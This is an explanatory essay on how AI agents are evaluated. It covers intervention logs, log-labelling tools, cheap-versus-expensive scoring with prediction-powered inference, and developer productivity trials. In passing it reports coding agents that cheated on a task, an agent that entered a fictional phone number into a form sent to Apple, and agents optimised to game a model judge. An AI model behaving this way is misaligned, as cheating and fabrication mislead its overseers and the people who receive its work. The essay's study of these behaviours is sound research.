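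It can also be hard to separate the agent's work from the human's. In one experiment that Kapoor and colleagues describe, two coding agents tried to train a model to act as a general-purpose computer. Both cheated when they worked alone, but one succeeded with human guidance. Recording interventions makes this help visible, though testers still have to decide what counts as an intervention. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, examined another CRUX run on the alarm question, which used the older Claude Opus 4.7. An operator sent the agent 57 messages, many of them about permissions. The operator wasn't supposed to direct the research, but a reader told only that the agent worked independently would probably expect fewer messages.

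A small amount of human input can have a large effect on what an agent produces. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent was given a research area in one or two sentences, then chose its own questions and wrote five papers without further research advice. During development, the kind of research it produced changed with those sentences. A log of interventions during the run could easily omit them, so testers should also publish their instructions and any tests they wrote.

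The internet also changes between runs. An agent that tries the App Store task next year may find better guides, or even the logs of the first attempt. Publishing logs therefore makes a study easier to check but harder to repeat fairly. Kirgis and colleagues avoided leaked answers by using two unpublished papers, but one is now public. They withheld the detailed logs for the other. As with tests that change their questions, rerunning an old model would make comparisons fairer but double the cost.

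Finally, the logs may be too long for anyone to read. The run that Pilditch and colleagues studied produced nearly 13 million tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading them would take about 650 hours. Kapoor and colleagues note that some logs run to hundreds of millions of tokens. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the shadow evaluations, the team spent more than a hundred hours analyzing logs.

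Transect, a tool built largely by the UK's AI Security Institute, uses AI models to label what an agent is doing at each point and links every label to the original text. In this run, it classified only two of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming a hypothesis. About three-quarters of the tokens went to writing and reviewing the paper, while only about 22,000 went to devising a solution. This fits the reviewers' complaint that the agents in the main study lacked new ideas.

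The labels may also be wrong or incomplete. The tool gave each output one main label, so it could have missed ideas that came up during other work. When the same model labelled the outputs five times, it gave 82% of them the same label each time, but Pilditch and colleagues had no human labels to check these against. A person can use the links to check any label that matters, but the links don't help with something important that the model missed.

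Publishing the logs lets other people look for what the first team missed, and monitoring the agent as it works can catch some mistakes before they affect anyone. A monitor that compared the agent's form entries with the information it had received might have stopped the fictional phone number from reaching Apple.

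## Can cheap tests stand in for expensive ones?

Reading an agent's logs closely takes people many hours, while a benchmark can score hundreds of answers in minutes for almost no money. A tester who can afford only a few expensive measurements might use them to correct many cheap ones. The savings depend mainly on how closely the two kinds of score correlate.

### The same dilemma in psychology and biology

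In his 1981 essay "Dilemmatics", the psychologist Joseph McGrath argued that no single study of human behaviour can maximise generality, control and realism at once. A researcher who watches people at work sees realistic behaviour but can't control what happens. Studying them in a laboratory gives the researcher more control but changes the situation. A survey can reach many kinds of people but takes their answers out of context, according to *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* (2023), which applies McGrath's ideas to AI.

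McGrath advised researchers to use several methods. In *Can Substantive Theorizing Really Save Us From Ourselves?* (1989), McGrath called each method "seriously, even fatally, flawed" and mocked researchers who think their own must be flawless because it avoids a rival method's flaws. Finkel, Eastwick and Reis, in *Replicability and Other Features of a High-Quality Science*, add that a body of research can do reasonably well on every aim even though no single study can. Some valuable studies are very hard to repeat, such as the eclipse observations that first tested Einstein's account of how gravity bends light.

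*The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) describes a similar conflict between generality, realism and precision. A faithful model of an ecosystem might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would take a lifetime, so biologists give up one of the three. Fishery researchers gave up generality to make precise predictions about one situation. Physicists who moved into biology gave up realism and wrote general equations that left out much of nature. Levins preferred to give up precision and predict only which of two quantities would be larger.

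Levins then checked whether several models with different simplifications led to the same conclusion. He called such a shared conclusion "the intersection of independent lies". For example, three models implied that species in uncertain environments evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. He trusted this more than the claim that fast-breeding species have smaller populations on average, because adding outside predators to a simple model could reverse that result.

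Critics later argued that the conflict isn't logically necessary, because some models can't trade these qualities against one another. *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* (2022) defends Levins by arguing that he was writing about people with limited abilities studying complex systems. Levins had also said in a 1993 reply that he meant the process of building models. In *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building* (2025), Rice argues that the debate has neglected such practical limits.

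In AI testing, the trade-off between realism and repeatability is better understood as a practical limit than a logical one. A test can be both realistic and repeatable, and a tester with more money can often improve both. Testers can also give identical copies of an agent the cheap test and the expensive one, and measure directly how well the cheap test predicts the expensive one. Psychologists can't do this with people because they can't wipe a person's memory between tests.

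In other ways AI is harder to study than fish, because developers can train their models on a benchmark and they replace those models every few months. Levins's check also requires the tests being compared to have different flaws. Two bug-fixing benchmarks that both rely on programmers' old tests may agree because they share a flaw, so agreement between a benchmark and a panel of maintainers is better evidence.

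### Correcting many cheap scores with a few expensive ones

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for combining the two kinds of score. In its simplest form:

Estimate = average cheap score on all tasks + average of (expensive score − cheap score) on a random sample

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 business memos and a model judge accepts 70% of them. Experts grade a random 100 and accept 58, while the judge accepts 72 of the same 100. The judge's acceptance rate is 14 points too high on the sample, so subtracting 14 points from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 56% for all 1,000 memos.

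Combining a small set of human grades with an LLM judge's grades works better than using either alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that the small human set gives an imprecise estimate and the judge's grades give a biased one.

A more general version gives the cheap scores a weight, w:

Estimate = average expensive score on the sample + w × (average cheap score on all tasks − average cheap score on the sample)

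The cheap scores show whether the sample was unusually easy or hard. In the example, the judge accepted 72% of the sample but 70% of all the memos, so the sample was probably a little easy and the experts' 58% should come down slightly. With w = 1, it comes down to 56%, as before. The best weight is the slope of the line that best predicts expensive scores from cheap ones. If the cheap scores don't help predict the expensive ones, the slope is zero and the estimate is just the experts' average.

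If ρ is the correlation between the two scores across tasks, and there are far more cheap scores than expensive ones, the best weight gives:

Variance = (1 − ρ²) × variance using the expensive scores alone

The number of expensive measurements needed for a given precision falls by the same factor:

| Correlation between cheap and expensive scores | Expensive measurements needed to match 100 without cheap scores |
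|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 75 |
| 0.2 | 96 |

A correlation of 0.8 between cheap and expensive test results cuts the amount of expensive testing needed by about two-thirds, but a correlation of 0.5, which many researchers would consider respectable, cuts it by only a quarter.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026) tested the method on six machine translation datasets, each with human scores for every system's translations of 1,098 to 1,955 passages. They repeatedly hid most of the human scores and tried to recover the true difference between two systems. The 95% confidence intervals based only on one AI judge's scores contained the true difference about 30% of the time. After correction with 20 to 200 human-scored passages, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those based on the human scores alone.

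For a comparison of two systems, the relevant correlation is between the difference in their automatic scores on a passage and the difference in their human scores on the same passage. Gao and colleagues found that the automatic measures that saved the most human work were often not the ones that best ranked whole systems. A benchmark that ranks models correctly may therefore be a poor substitute for experts on individual tasks.

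Savings are also smaller for agents than for translation systems, because the agent has to do each extra task before it can be graded. Suppose an expert review costs $100 per task, and running the agent and marking its work automatically costs $4. Reviewing 100 tasks then costs $10,400. If the tester adds 300 tasks marked only automatically, and the automatic and expert scores have a correlation of 0.8, 45 reviews give the same precision and the total falls to about $5,900. With a correlation of 0.5, the tester needs 81 reviews and pays about $9,600, saving only about $800.

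### How well do cheap scores predict expensive ones?

The correlations may be quite low on open-ended work. OpenAI's AI judge for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time. If wins and losses are equally common and there are no ties, an agreement rate of *a* corresponds to a correlation of 2*a* − 1, which is 0.32 here. At that correlation, the judge would save only about 10% of the expert comparisons. GDPval's experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, so even a free verdict from a second expert would save only 18%. These savings are small largely because a single expert's verdict is a noisy measurement.

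Agreement rates can be misleading, as with the Remote Labor Index. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched people's preferences in 68% of chatbot comparisons, but the correlation between its preferences and theirs was only 0.18. Using such a judge would reduce the number of human votes needed by about 3%.

The method can produce a useful ranking on questions with definite answers. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) reports an experiment that corrected model judges with the true grades for 5% of the questions. The resulting rankings correlated with the true ranking at 0.77 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 0.79 on Omni-MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Both figures are uncertain, with intervals from below 0.5 to about 0.9.

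METR's study of maintainers allows a similar calculation for bug fixing. About 56% of the AI patches passed the automatic tests, and maintainers would have merged about 21% of all the patches. If maintainers would reject nearly every patch that fails the tests, the correlation between passing and merging is about 0.46. Using the test results would then reduce the number of maintainer reviews needed by about a fifth.

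The tester can save much more by choosing which patches to review. A patch that fails the tests is almost certainly unacceptable, so reviewing it adds little information. If maintainers review only patches that pass, 44 reviews are as informative as 100 reviews of randomly chosen patches. They should still review a few failing patches, as they did for METR, in case the tests reject good work. Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) propose a general version of this idea in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*. Their method divides one budget between several cheap predictors with different prices, and sends experts more of the cases that the predictors leave most in doubt.

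Correlations between whole benchmarks are often higher, but they can be misleading. In October, Cognition published six models' scores on versions 1.1 and 2.0 of FrontierCode, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.93. But a straight line fitted to the six results predicts a score of about 32% for Cognition's SWE-2 on version 2.0. It scored 23.9%, behind two models it had beaten on version 1.1.

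A correlation between benchmarks also looks stronger when the models tested vary widely in ability. Suppose two benchmarks measure mostly the same ability, but a model's score on the second typically differs by 5 points from what the first would predict. Across old and new models whose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation is 0.97. Among a few leading models with a standard deviation of 3 points, it is only 0.51. The cheap benchmark is therefore good for separating strong models from weak ones, but less reliable for choosing between strong models, which is what most buyers are doing.

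### Benchmark gains and field trials

Benchmarks are cheap partly because they leave out the person using the AI. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that measured this person's productivity directly. It ran from February to June 2025 with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most who used AI chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

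Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. The interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so a small slowdown is possible but a large speedup is unlikely. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively.

Becker and colleagues cite two cheaper laboratory experiments that had found the opposite, with AI making programmers 56% and 21% faster. In the first, programmers built a very simple web server and could see the tests it had to pass. The METR trial used mature projects with high standards, and its timings included any changes made after another programmer's review. The studies also differed in their programmers and AI tools, so realism alone may not explain the different results. But someone who relied on the laboratory results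 would have wrongly expected AI to speed up the developers in the METR trial.

Paying the developers in the trial must have cost about $74,000. They earned $150 an hour, and the 143 hours of screen recordings that the researchers labelled made up 29% of their working time. By the time the results appeared, the tools were already changing.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI now cut task time by an estimated 18% for developers who had also taken part in the first trial, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For new recruits the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks its estimates of the speedup are probably too low because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

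Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. The trial therefore missed some of the people and tasks that AI probably helps most.

Surveys avoid this problem, but people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. The developers in that trial thought tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI when they took 1.19 times as long, an error of a factor of about 1.5. There is little reason to trust a correction that divides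 the survey's 2 by 1.5 to get about 1.3, because the 1.5 comes from different people using older tools, and from a question about time rather than value.

Counting lines of code also takes little effort. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. Becker and colleagues had avoided counting lines because AI can write longer code that does the same job.

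Epoch AI instead had model judges estimate how long engineers would have needed to produce the same code without AI. It treats the result as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

### When the correction fails

A correction measured on one model may not apply to another. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating a single trial as evidence about one configuration of model, task and users. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) distinguishes two risks of using substitutes. Testing a cheaper model in place of the real one threatens external validity, while using a cheaper measure of success threatens construct validity.

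Suppose a developer trains a new agent to score well with the judge that graded the 1,000 memos, and the judge now accepts 90% of the agent's memos. If the tester subtracts the old gap of 14 points, the estimate of expert acceptance is 76%. But if experts would accept only 60%, the gap has grown to 30 points, and the tester could not detect this by collecting more judge scores.

A fresh random sample of expert grades would correct the estimate. The judge's scores would probably also correlate less with the experts' verdicts, so the tester would need more expert grades for the same precision. If the judge and the experts disagree on about a third of the memos, the measured gap has a standard error of about 10 points with 25 memos and about 5 with 100. With 25 memos, the tester could easily miss the increase in the gap from 14 points to 30.

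Very small samples are also a problem because the tester has to estimate both the best weight and the margin of error from the same few scores. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, a standard significance test gave too many false alarms on such samples. A test that compares the result with 1,000 random reshufflings of the data was more reliable but less likely to detect a real difference.

The method can't repair a biased set of expensive measurements, because it uses them as the ground truth. Suppose a programmer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI cuts the time by 50% on 40% of them and by 10% on the rest. The true saving is 26%. If she withholds the tasks on which AI helps most from a trial, the trial will measure a saving of 10%, and using that result to correct the cheap estimates will pull them all towards 10%. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with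 higher pay, so that fewer people and tasks drop out.

Open-world evaluations usually produce too few results to calculate a correction. Two results always lie on a straight line, so the correlation between the cheap and expensive scores is 1 or −1 unless the two scores on either test are equal. Testers can still use Levins's approach by checking whether very different evaluations reveal the same weakness. In SWE-Marathon, which uses hidden tests, agents often stopped too early. In the shadow evaluations, which researchers graded, the Claude agents left much of their budgets unspent. The two evaluations have different flaws, so finding similar behaviour in both makes it more likely that some agents give up too soon. However, GPT-5.6 Sol used its whole budget, so the weakness may not extend to every model.
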